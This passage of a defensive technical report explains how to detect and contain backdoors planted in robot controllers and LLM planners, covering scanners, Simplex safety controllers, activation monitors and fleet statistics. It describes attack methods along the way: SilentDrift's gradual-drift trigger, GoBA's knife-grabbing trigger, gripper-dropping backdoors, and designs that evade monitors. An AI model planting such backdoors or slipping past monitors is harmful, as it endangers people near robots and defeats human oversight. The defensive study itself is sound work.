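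Microsoft says its scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and should be one defence among several. A model may also leak much less about a trigger based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a planted backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Researchers drew 512 samples of text from the model without giving it a request. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The experiment tested only whether the model leaks its trigger, not the complete scanner.

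Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for meaning-based triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, in models whose planted action they already knew. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger, which would add a round of training to the acceptance process.

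The Binghamton planner's trigger is a word and its harmful plan is nearly fixed, which should help Microsoft's scanner detect the backdoor. However, the backdoor is in a set of learned input vectors, and training such vectors is not one of the four methods that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. The Binghamton team also chose its triggers so that other words would rarely activate the backdoor, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

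### Scanning a VLA model

Neither TrojAI nor Microsoft provides evidence that these scanners work on VLA models. TrojAI's rounds covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models, cybersecurity models and small controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Microsoft tested only language models and says it has not yet explored multimodal models, which take more than one kind of input. A VLA model takes both images and text, and its trigger could be an object or a joint angle rather than text. In Syeda and Elmahallawy's tests, two detection checks flagged the joint-angle backdoor, but only on inputs that already contained the trigger.

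If a supplier says it has scanned a VLA controller, the buyer should ask how the scanner performed on clean and backdoored copies of the same model. If nobody has tested this, the buyer can commission a small test. A contractor could train several copies with a harmless planted behaviour, such as pausing when a green cube appears, and several without it, then run the scanner without knowing which are which. This would show whether the scanner can find one simple backdoor in that design, though a skilled attacker's backdoor could be harder to find.

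### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of a million models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged models, about 1.8%, have a backdoor. Among the models that pass, about 1 in 9,500 has one. Compared with an unscanned model, a flagged model is about 18 times more likely to have a backdoor, and one that passed is about nine times less likely.

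The share of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for robot controllers. If gaps in a supplier's records led the buyer to put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10 before the scan, the same flag would be right about 67% of the time, and about 1 in 87 of the models that passed would have a backdoor. A buyer can therefore interpret a scan result better after checking the model's provenance.

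A scanner with a high AUC can still perform worse than the one in this example. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 would have to flag about 15% of clean models to catch 90% of the backdoored ones. Only 0.6% of the flagged models would then have a backdoor. Buyers should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the scanner uses.

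### After a flag

A scanner's flag justifies keeping the controller off working robots, but not accusing the supplier. The buyer should save the exact file, its hash and the scanner's output, then test any trigger the scanner reported. These tests should run in a simulator, or offline with no motors connected. If the same input repeatedly produces a dangerous command, the buyer should reject the controller, whether the cause is a planted backdoor or a shortcut the model learned in ordinary training.

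Running the suspected trigger through the base model can show where the behaviour came from. If the base model reacts the same way, the problem was probably there before the supplier started work. If only the supplier's version reacts, the buyer should ask for the fine-tuning data and look for examples that resemble the trigger.

If the reported trigger does nothing, or the scanner doesn't report one, a second scan of a different type can help. If the second scan had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, a second flag would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1.8% to about 24%. But one natural shortcut could cause both scanners to flag a clean model, so the real figure may be lower.

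If nobody can explain the flag, the buyer should not accept the model and should ask the supplier to train a new controller from checked data and a fresh copy of the code. Repairing the suspect model is riskier because completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem.

### After a clean scan

The acceptance record should state which file passed, which version of the scanner the buyer used, and what kinds of trigger that version can find. For the Porter 2, an entry of "no backdoor found" would be misleading if the scanner had searched only for trigger words, since the robot also responds to camera images.

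A scan result applies only to the file scanned, so every update needs a new scan. The buyer should scan the weights before they are converted to the on-board format, because conversion can hide a backdoor's traces or create patterns that resemble them. The buyer should also keep the original weights and rescan them when a better scanner appears, even if the robots have worked normally for months.

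## Limiting what the machine can do whatever its controller commands

A clean scan can't rule out a backdoor, so a robot's designers should assume that its learned controller might command anything. They can put a safety controller, a simple and separately built system, between the learned controller and the motors. The safety controller can overrule the learned controller to keep the machine within fixed limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from people. It works the same way whether a dangerous command comes from a backdoor, an intruder or a mistake in training.

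### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. An early version, the Simplex architecture, came from Carnegie Mellon University. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents it as a way for factories to install new control software without the risk that a bug would halt production. The new software controls the equipment, and a simpler, trusted program is ready to take over.

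One approach divides a machine's possible states into three groups. Operational states are the ones it needs for its work, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. For a machine working near a cliff, this is the distance from its work area to the edge.

On a robot, the arrangement repeats the same steps many times a second:

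1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where the command would take the machine. It then checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the machine from there to a safe state, such as parked, seated or powered down.
3. If the backup could do so, a switch passes the command to the motors.
4. If not, the switch disconnects the learned controller and the backup takes over.

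The safety controller consists of the monitor, the switch and the backup. Its designers don't have to prove anything about the learned controller, but they do have to work out which states the backup can recover from. If they count too many states as recoverable, the monitor will act too late, and if they count too few, it will keep interrupting normal work.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated a computer balancing a pendulum and invited the audience to put any bugs they liked into the control software. The bugs could not make the control worse. A second version used three computers that monitored one another and could withstand an attacker with full administrator rights on one of them.

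Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) considered attacks in more detail in *S3A*, which extended Simplex to security after the Stuxnet worm showed that outsiders could attack industrial machinery through its software.

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person who is standing still. The safety controller takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes at 3 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and braking a, the stopping distance is:

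vt + v²/(2a) = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.45 + 0.375 = 0.825 m

The monitor must therefore act before the person is within 0.825 metres. Changing one assumption at a time can make this distance much longer.

| Situation | Robot's movement while reacting | Robot's movement while braking | Person's movement | Distance needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.45 m | 0.375 m | 0 | 0.825 m |
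| Slippery floor, so braking is only 1.5 m/s² | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | 0 | 1.2 m |
| Robot speeds up at 2 m/s² until the brakes come on | 0.54 m | 0.735 m | 0 | 1.275 m |
| Person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.375 m | 1.2 m | 2.025 m |
| Robot is moving at 3 m/s | 0.9 m | 1.5 m | 0 | 2.4 m |

The usual formula assumes that the robot's speed stays constant during the reaction time. A hostile controller could make the robot accelerate during that time, so the designer should either allow for the acceleration or have the safety controller cap the speed at 1.5 m/s.

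The designer also has to add the distance the robot can cover between two checks and the possible error in the distance sensor. With a check every 0.1 seconds and a sensor error of up to 5 centimetres, the first figure rises from 0.825 to 1.025 metres.

### Tests on a robot and an aircraft

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex system on a wheeled robot designed for work such as delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The team calculated in advance which states two simple path-following controllers could recover from, then introduced faults into the main controller.

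In an idealised simulation, the monitor predicted the robot's motion only 0.05 seconds ahead, and the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres. The calculation had left out wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting 0.5 seconds ahead still allowed three violations, but at 0.75 seconds the robot stayed within 0.68 metres of its path.

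The 0.75-second result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the system is safe. It covers 70 interventions without a violation, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a failure rate of about 4%. Buyers should ask for tests on the actual machine, since a setting that passed in simulation failed badly on the hardware.

Jäger and colleagues also tried the system with a controller trained on human driving. In three runs, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run. This controller had no known backdoor, so the tests with deliberate faults are better evidence of how the system would handle a hostile one. The monitor's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, a small part of the 50-millisecond control cycle.

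An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to fly it to safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that prevents ground collisions by rolling the aircraft and pulling it up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their system mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

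final command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ is 0 in normal flight and rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system enforced limits on altitude, location and g-force even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human flew the aircraft in these tests, but a pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a hostile controller.

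Mixing commands can be unsafe on other machines. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the two commands may cancel out and send the robot straight toward the obstacle. Jäger and colleagues chose to switch between controllers partly because it is difficult to prove that a mixture of two controllers is safe.

### Speed, force, workspace and tools

A speed limit reduces both the stopping distance and the harm in a collision. An 80-kilogram robot has 90 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s, but only 10 at 0.5 m/s. Its stopping distance falls from 0.825 metres to 0.19. The lower limit also makes a 30-metre trip take a minute instead of 20 seconds, so many designers would apply it only when people are nearby.

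A force limit caps how hard an arm can push or squeeze. This helps if the arm traps someone against a shelf, but a knife can cut skin with very little force. Sharp or hot tools therefore need their own limits. For example, a lock could hold a knife in its guard unless the arm is inside a closed work cell.

Workspace limits keep the machine, or part of it, out of certain areas. A solid stop on an arm's joint is very hard for software to defeat, but it can't adapt when a person walks into the permitted area. A laser scanner can, as long as the robot isn't carrying something that blocks its view. The Porter 2, the fictional warehouse robot, might hold a large box in front of its scanner, so its safety controller should stop the robot whenever the scanner is blocked.

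### How industrial robots stop

ISO, the international standards body, published the third edition of ISO 10218-1, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Robot makers use it alongside IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop.

| Stop category | What happens | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Nothing controls the machine's path as it comes to rest |
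| 1 | The machine stops under power, then the motors lose power | Something must control the machine until it has stopped |
| 2 | The machine stops under power and the motors stay on | The motors can still move the machine |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is useful for a brief pause, for example to let someone walk past, but the safety controller must keep checking that the machine stays still.

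In a category 1 stop, the safety controller should apply the brakes itself and cut the power if the machine doesn't slow down as expected. If it only sends the learned controller a command to slow down, a backdoored model could fail to carry out that command.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

A robot that balances on two legs will fall if it loses power. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, roughly seven times its kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 m/s. If someone is standing beside it, cutting the power could be more dangerous than letting it keep walking.

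A car on a motorway keeps rolling when its motor loses power, possibly with heavier steering, and may come to rest in a lane where other drivers can hit it. Its backup controller has to keep control of the steering and brakes until the car is off the road.

These machines have to complete a manoeuvre, such as sitting down or pulling over, to reach a safe state, so the monitor has to act early enough for them to finish it. If a walking robot needs two seconds to slow steadily from 1.5 m/s and sit, it will travel 1.5 metres in that time. The 0.3-second reaction adds 0.45 metres, for a total of 1.95 metres, more than twice the wheeled robot's distance.

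The backup also becomes harder to trust, because it has to balance the robot while stopping it, and in some designs it may itself be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use a backup that nobody has proved safe in advance, by having a separate program check its plans while the machine runs. In a case study with groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. A learned backup should still come from a different source than the main controller, since one poisoned dataset could otherwise compromise both.

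Standards for balancing robots are still incomplete. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots and that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. Novanta, a company involved in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean publication around the middle of 2028.

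The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a buyer who wants to use a humanoid robot in a shop can't rely on it. It also doesn't apply to road vehicles or to robots in homes. In the meantime, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, users of two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls.

### Keeping the safety controller separate

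A safety controller offers little protection if the learned controller, or someone who has taken over its computer, can change the limits. The flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU, for example, gave an attacker full control of the computer that runs the robot's movements. If the safety program had been on that computer, the attacker could have switched it off.

The safety controller should have its own processor. Even a formally verified safety program is vulnerable to errors in the operating system and processor it runs on, as Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*.

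The safety controller should have its own sensors where possible, and sole control of the connection to the motors. The learned controller and its network may propose movements, but must be unable to change the safety controller's software, settings or sensor readings. The fleet's operator can send a stop command through a separate channel that can't loosen any limits.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built much of this into a small rover. They used one chip to save space and power, and divided it into two isolated parts with a hypervisor, a program that keeps software systems separate. The trusted part was connected to the laser scanner and motors and had no internet access. The other part ran the neural network and had the camera and a wireless connection. Data passed between them through two one-way channels. The neural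 network steered using laser scanner distances sent by the trusted part, and the camera only read a code marking the end of the course. If a robot with this design also used camera images to steer, a visual trigger could make its controller misbehave, but the monitor would still rely only on the laser scanner.

As the rover approached an obstacle, the trusted part capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and stopped it if it got closer still. After a stop, a person had to approve the restart. This rule is sensible when the controller may have a backdoor, because the trigger may still be present and an automatic restart would give the controller another chance to do harm.

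The team drove the rover toward a wall at nearly its top speed of about 3 m/s to check that it would stop in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it during a normal run, the monitor issued a stop command within 0.1 seconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the neural network's speed commands. The rover still finished its 20-metre course, and the trusted part slowed it near the walls.

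However, the protection at the sides partly relied on the untrusted controller. Larger safety zones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor about 2 metres wide, so Nesti and colleagues used smaller ones, reasoning that the neural network normally never commands more than 1 m/s. A hostile controller might exceed that limit, so the trusted part should enforce it. Because both parts share one chip, a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware could also affect both.

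A buyer can test a safety controller without finding a backdoor's trigger. For the Porter 2, testers could replace the learned controller with a program that sends the worst commands they can think of, such as full speed towards a dummy or sudden reversals, or that stops sending commands. They should repeat the tests with the heaviest load, on the most slippery floor and with the scanner blocked. If the limits hold, they will protect people from the same behaviour in the learned controller, whatever causes it.

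### Harm that stays within the limits

A robot can obey every limit on speed and force and still do the wrong thing. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes an arm miss its target through a series of small errors. Many VLA models observe the scene once and then plan a whole batch of movements, a method called action chunking. Each movement starts where the last one ended, so an error of 1 millimetre per step becomes 5 centimetres after 50 steps, before the model observes the scene again.

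The attacker alters the last part of a recorded demonstration, when the gripper is close to the object, and adds a small red dot to the image. To avoid a sudden jerk, the extra movement follows a smooth curve:

S(τ) = 6τ⁵ − 15τ⁴ + 10τ³

Here τ runs from 0 at the start of the altered section to 1 at the end. The curve rises from 0 to 1, and its slope and curvature are zero at both ends, so the change starts gradually. If the arm makes 50 steps a second, an error of 1 millimetre per step adds only 5 centimetres a second to its speed.

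The team altered one demonstration per task, less than 2% of the total, and tested two VLA models in the LIBERO simulator, with no real robot. One of them, VLA-Adapter, completed 95.3% of tasks without the trigger and about 6.5% with it. This relative drop of 93.2% is the attack success rate. It counts failures to complete a task, not injuries.

The attack may be easier to detect than the paper suggests. The attack formula adds the curve to each movement command, so the extra speed peaks at the end of the altered section. If the arm is still moving when the attack ends, its speed could change suddenly enough to exceed an acceleration limit.

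A safety controller that measures the arm's position at every step would also stop the arm from drifting into a forbidden area. It wouldn't stop a gripper from closing 5 centimetres to the side of a cup, because that space is permitted. Having the robot look at the scene again after every step made the attack much less effective in the team's tests, but this requires more computing and can slow the robot.

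Some harmful actions need no unusual movement. Opening a gripper is part of normal work, but opening it too early can drop a heavy box on someone's foot. A hospital robot can deliver the wrong medicine at a safe speed. In the Binghamton demonstration, cutting an apple and cutting the model hand involved the same knife and similar movements, so a limit on speed or force would have affected both in much the same way.

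### Limits on the task

A designer can handle some of these cases by limiting what the robot may do at each stage of a task. The Porter 2's safety controller could keep the gripper closed until a sensor detects a shelf or table under the box. A barcode reader could check each item against the order before the robot hands it over. A kitchen robot's knife could stay locked whenever a light barrier detects something in the cutting area that shouldn't be there.

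These checks should use simple sensors where possible. If a second neural network decides whether an object is an apple or a hand, the designer must also check that network for backdoors and ordinary mistakes. It may still be worth adding, especially if it comes from a different supplier, but it can't offer the same assurance as a barcode or a mechanical lock.

Each rule will also block some legitimate work. If the Porter 2 may release boxes only above a shelf or table, it can't put one on the floor when a worker asks. The example fleet does a million runs a day, so a check that wrongly stops 0.1% of them would cause 1,000 unnecessary stops. At five minutes each, those stops would take about 83 hours of staff time a day.

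These limits reduce the usefulness of general-purpose robots the most. People buy VLA models because they can respond to new instructions, but a designer can write precise limits only for tasks that somebody has thought of. A buyer could first bar the robot from tasks in which a dropped load, a wrong item or a misplaced tool could injure someone, until suitable checks are in place.

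## Noticing an activated backdoor in one robot and across a fleet

A robot can do harm without exceeding any of its limits, so its operator also needs a way to notice when something goes wrong. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a controller while it runs and raises an alarm if something looks abnormal. The simplest kind tracks the robot's movements, but the same movement, such as picking up a knife, may be right in one task and wrong in another. Several recent monitors therefore also check the model's internal signals.

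### How TMT works

*TMT* (2026) describes a monitor for VLA models that learns only from normal runs. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model, but must be able to read the model's internal signals while the robot works.

A VLA model turns its inputs into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a patch of the image or a piece of the instruction. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the numbers. TMT calculates two scores for every query, which is a request to the model for the robot's next movements.

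One score measures how unusual the tokens are. During training, TMT mixes tokens from normal runs with random noise, and a small network learns to predict the noise minus the tokens. In use, TMT adds no noise. Random noise averages zero, so the network's best prediction is now the tokens with their signs reversed. If X is the tokens and f(X) the prediction, adding the two should leave almost nothing for a normal input. The score is the average squared remainder:

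‖X + f(X)‖² / (number of values in X)

Suppose a normal input is (0.8, 0.3) and the network predicts (−0.7, −0.4). The remainders are 0.1 and −0.1, so the score is 0.01. If a trigger changes the input to (0.2, 0.9) and the network makes the same prediction, because it has only learned normal inputs, the remainders are −0.5 and 0.5 and the score rises to 0.25. (The real network also receives an average of the tokens from the previous query, which tells it what the robot was just looking at.)

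For the other score, a second small network takes the signals in one layer and predicts how the next layer will change them. The score is the network's average error on the tokens where its predictions are worst. TMT raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold. The team sets each threshold using normal runs kept out of the training.

### What TMT caught

The team tested TMT in the LIBERO simulator on compromised versions of OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA model. They trained the monitor on three long tasks and tested it on seven others. This is a hard test because a monitor can flag an unfamiliar task as if it were a trigger. BadVLA makes the arm fail, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. The third attack, GoBA, makes the arm pick up a trigger object in the scene instead of the object the user asked for.

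| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs with a false alarm | Average delay, in queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *BadVLA* | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| *DropVLA* | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |

Watching for clumsy behaviour isn't enough, because in a GoBA attack the arm moves smoothly towards the wrong goal. ReDiffuser, one of the rival methods in the comparison, detected every *BadVLA* run but only 15.14% of the GoBA runs.

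The false-alarm rates differ even though no trigger was present, because each attack produces a different compromised model. A buyer doesn't know which of these models theirs resembles, if any, so they can't tell which rate to expect.

The figures also depend on TMT having already caught one suspicious run on a familiar task, because it chooses to watch the layer whose signals deviated most in that run. Until then, a new fleet has much weaker protection than the table shows, since its operator has only the score for unusual tokens. On unfamiliar tasks, that score alone caught 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of *DropVLA* runs. On familiar tasks it caught 95.4% and 100%, so it could plausibly catch the first incident there.

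An operator can improve detection by recording normal runs of every task the robots do. When the team trained TMT on all the tasks, the full monitor caught 95.4% of GoBA runs with 0.6% false alarms, and all of the *DropVLA* runs with 1.25% false alarms. This approach suits a warehouse robot with a fixed list of jobs better than a robot that takes new instructions every day.

The team also tried TMT against GoBA on a physical WidowX arm. In one demonstration, the arm was told to put a carrot in a pot, but an aubergine acted as the trigger and the arm instead picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the table. The team trained the monitor on two tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. It caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms. Even if all 60 test runs had been normal, the absence of false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 5%.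 A much simpler monitor that uses only readings of the robot's own state did equally well, so the test may have been easy.

### The cost of false alarms

The false alarm rates are per run, so they apply directly to the example fleet's 1,000,000 runs a day. A rate of 0.57% means 5,700 false alarms a day, and 8.57% means 85,700. If each alarm takes one minute to check, the lower rate would require 95 hours of work a day, or 12 people on eight-hour shifts. The higher rate would require about 1,430 hours, or 179 people.

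If the backdoor's trigger appears by accident once a day, only about one alarm in 5,700 is real, even if the detector catches every activation. People who dismiss thousands of false alarms will probably dismiss the real one too.

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in service. The percentages published for *DropVLA* are consistent with a test of 250 normal runs. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 250 runs allows a true rate of up to 1.2%, or 12,000 false alarms a day at a million runs a day. The 0.57% figure is consistent with two false alarms in 350 runs, so the true rate could be from about 0.07% to 2%.

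Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers, sometimes nearly all of them. STRIP, an older method in the same comparison, had an AUC of 0.94 on GoBA but caught only 4% of triggered runs at its chosen threshold.

### Masking the trigger and carrying on

Some monitors try to remove the trigger from the camera image so that the robot can finish its job. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, use a pattern they found in two kinds of compromised model. The model is normally more certain about some parts of an image than others, but when a trigger appears, its uncertainty becomes nearly the same across the whole image.

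The formula for uncertainty helps explain this. If e is the evidence the model has gathered about one part of the image, scaled by the size of the model's vocabulary, the uncertainty for that part is 1/(e + 2). Suppose three parts have evidence of 1, 4 and 8, which gives uncertainties of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.10. If the trigger adds 100 to all three, the uncertainties become 0.0097, 0.0094 and 0.0091, and the contrast between them almost disappears.

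TrustVLA combines this sign with other measures of how evidence builds up through the layers. If the total score passes a threshold set from normal runs, it looks for the cause:

1. It picks out parts of the image that receive unusually high attention in the later layers.
2. It covers each candidate region in turn and recalculates the score.
3. If covering a small region, up to about 6% of the image, brings the score back to normal, it fills that region in from the surrounding picture and lets the model continue.
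4. If no small region does this, it halts the robot.

In simulation, TrustVLA caught 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for one attack and all 2,000 for another, with no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs for each. The robot arm completed between 84% and 97.6% of triggered tasks with the defence, and none without it. In normal runs, the checks added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each query, on top of the little over 100 milliseconds the model took.

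The real arm did less well. With a purple block as the trigger, it completed only 1 of 30 runs on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, it completed 15 of 30 runs when putting toy strawberries in a bowl and 24 of 30 when stacking blocks. The compromised model completed only 17 and 28 runs without any trigger, so the defence recovered most of the performance lost to the trigger.

*TMT* tests TrustVLA on the three attacks in the table above and reports much worse results. TrustVLA matched TMT on *BadVLA*, but on GoBA it caught 18% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 50.86% of normal ones. It caught almost none of the *DropVLA* runs. A rival team ran this test with its own adaptation of TrustVLA, so the figures may understate the method's performance. The *DropVLA* trigger also included a word, and Fu and colleagues claim protection only against visual triggers. But GoBA's trigger is a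 visible object, which TrustVLA should have been able to detect.

In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a related method called Bera. They found that clean and triggered images produce similar attention in a model's early layers, but that attention shifts to the trigger in later layers. Bera looks for tokens that are far from those in normal runs and draw unusual attention. It masks the matching parts of the image, and a separate network rebuilds them before the model processes the image.

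The team tested Bera on physical robots with two VLA models and four tasks, such as lifting a cube and shaking hands, with 30 trials of each. The trigger was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the view. Bera cut the attack success rate from at least 90% to between 3.33% and 13.33%. With Bera, the robot running one of the models completed its task correctly in 74% of triggered trials on average. In many of the rest, it neither carried out the attack nor finished the task. Bera was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fit naturally into the scene.

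Carrying on after repairing an image can also be dangerous in a way that success rates don't measure. If the trigger is a red glove that someone is wearing, the defence may erase the person's hand from the image. The safety controller should therefore never use the repaired image. The robot should also report every repair, because otherwise a fleet could meet the same trigger hundreds of times without anyone knowing.

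An attacker may also design a backdoor to evade monitors. Fu and colleagues trained two models to keep their triggered signals close to normal, but TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs of each. Syeda and Elmahallawy, however, found that one anomaly detector's success rate was only 1% to 18% against some backdoor designs, compared with 96% to 98% against an earlier attack. Another detector still flagged those designs on the two main datasets.

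### Checking a planner's steps

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge the steps that a planner writes out. It first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from its description of the room. The judge then considers each step along with the earlier steps and the current state of the room. If it finds a step harmful, the robot stops. If not, another call to a language model updates the description, and the judge considers the next step.

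Context matters because a harmful plan can consist of individually harmless steps. Popular Science gives the example of a robot throwing away a cardboard box, which is fine unless the robot put someone's medication in the box a few steps earlier.

The team tested six language models as judges. They started with 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into them, sometimes spreading it among innocent steps. When each judge read the whole plan at once, at least 90% of the plans it flagged were harmful. The judges caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans.

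Going step by step helped the three weaker judges catch more harmful plans. The other three caught about as many as before but raised more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, for example, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 93% to 69%. These judges flagged steps that only looked suspicious or wasteful, such as walking towards a rubbish bin or throwing out clean towels. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

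A much smaller share of plans would be harmful in a working fleet than in the test, so most alarms would be false. If half of the test plans were harmful, the most precise judge, GPT-OSS-120B reading whole plans, would have flagged about 3.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a fleet that makes a million plans a day would have about 33,000 false alarms daily.

PROTEA has an advantage over a monitor inside a VLA model. Its judge receives the plan and information about the room but not the user's request, so a trigger word in the request doesn't reach it. The judge should still come from a different source than the planner. The test doesn't show how well PROTEA handles plans from a backdoored planner, because the researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves.

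### What an alarm should do

An alarm can prevent harm only if

detection delay + reaction time + stopping time < time from activation to harm

*TMT* gives its delays in queries. If a robot sends a query every 0.4 seconds, the average delay for GoBA is about 0.1 seconds. An arm that has to reach for a knife, pick it up and carry it towards someone needs several seconds, so the alarm would usually come in time. At the same query rate, the *DropVLA* delay is about 2.3 seconds. That attack opens the gripper almost at once, and a box dropped from one metre hits the floor in 0.45 seconds. The alarm would come too late to prevent an injury, but the safety controller's limits on the gripper can prevent it.

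These delays are also averages over the runs that TMT caught. In about a quarter of the *DropVLA* runs, no alarm ever came.

Because most alarms are false, the first response should cause little disruption. After an alarm, the safety controller could slow the robot to 0.5 m/s and keep its gripper closed for ten seconds while the monitor checks again. With 5,700 false alarms a day, robots across the fleet would spend a total of about 16 hours a day running slowly. Stopping the robot for five minutes at each alarm would instead add up to 475 hours of downtime. At 85,700 false alarms a day, the five-minute stops would put each robot out of service for an average of 43 minutes a day.

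If the alarm persists, the robot should hold still and ask a person whether to continue. To decide, the person needs to see the camera image, the instruction and the controller's planned movement. The robot should go straight to its safe state if it is holding something sharp or hot, if someone is close, or if nobody answers within a set time.

Each alarm should also save the sensor readings, the instruction, the controller's output, the commands the motors received, and the model's hash. Engineers will need all of these to find the cause.

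### Recognising a common cause

One robot that stops for no clear reason tells its operator very little. Ten thousand robots can show a pattern.

Suppose the example fleet normally has 20 unexplained stops a day. If the stops are independent of one another, the number on any day follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 45 or more is

Σ e^(−20) 20^k / k!, summed over k = 45, 46, 47, …

A day with 45 stops would occur by chance about once in a million days, so the operator should look for a common cause.

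Real stops are not fully independent. A wet floor can stop six robots in an hour, and Mondays may have more stops than Sundays. A Poisson count with an average of 20 has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the fleet's records show 8 instead, a day with 45 stops could happen about twice a year under the negative binomial distribution, a common choice for counts that cluster. The operator should set the threshold from past records and treat the one-in-a-million figure as the ideal case.

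It also helps to count one specific kind of failure, such as unexplained stops. The fleet has about 50,000 ordinary failures a day, and chance alone can move that total by a couple of hundred, so 25 extra failures would not stand out. If those 25 were all unexplained stops, they would be obvious in a separate count of such stops, which is normally 20 a day.

The next step is to see what the stops have in common: the controller's version, the hour, the place, the task, or an object in view. Suppose 9,000 robots run an old version and 1,000 run a new one, and the 45 stops divide like this:

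| Version | Robots | Stops expected | Stops observed | Stops per 1,000 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 9,000 | 18 | 19 | 2.1 |
| New | 1,000 | 2 | 26 | 26 |

The new version stops about 12 times as often. The operator has to compare rates, not just counts. If 90% of the stops involved the old version, that wouldn't be evidence against it, since 90% of the robots run it.

Dividing the data by warehouse can also reveal a problem too small to show in the fleet's total. Suppose a trigger causes five stops in one day at a warehouse with 100 robots, which normally has one stop every five days. The fleet's daily total rises from 20 to about 25, and a total that high occurs by chance on about one day in six. Five or more stops at that warehouse would occur by chance on only about one day in 440,000.

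The more comparisons an operator makes, the more false alarms they should expect. Checking every combination of 24 hours, 50 sites and 10 versions takes 12,000 comparisons a day. If the threshold allows one false alarm per thousand comparisons, the operator would get about 12 a day. At one per million, they would get one roughly every 83 days.

Monitor alarms can be useful in the same way, even when individual alarms are unreliable. If a fleet normally produces 5,700 false alarms a day, the total typically varies by about 75 in either direction by chance. An extra 300 alarms would stand out, but a backdoor that activates once a day would not.

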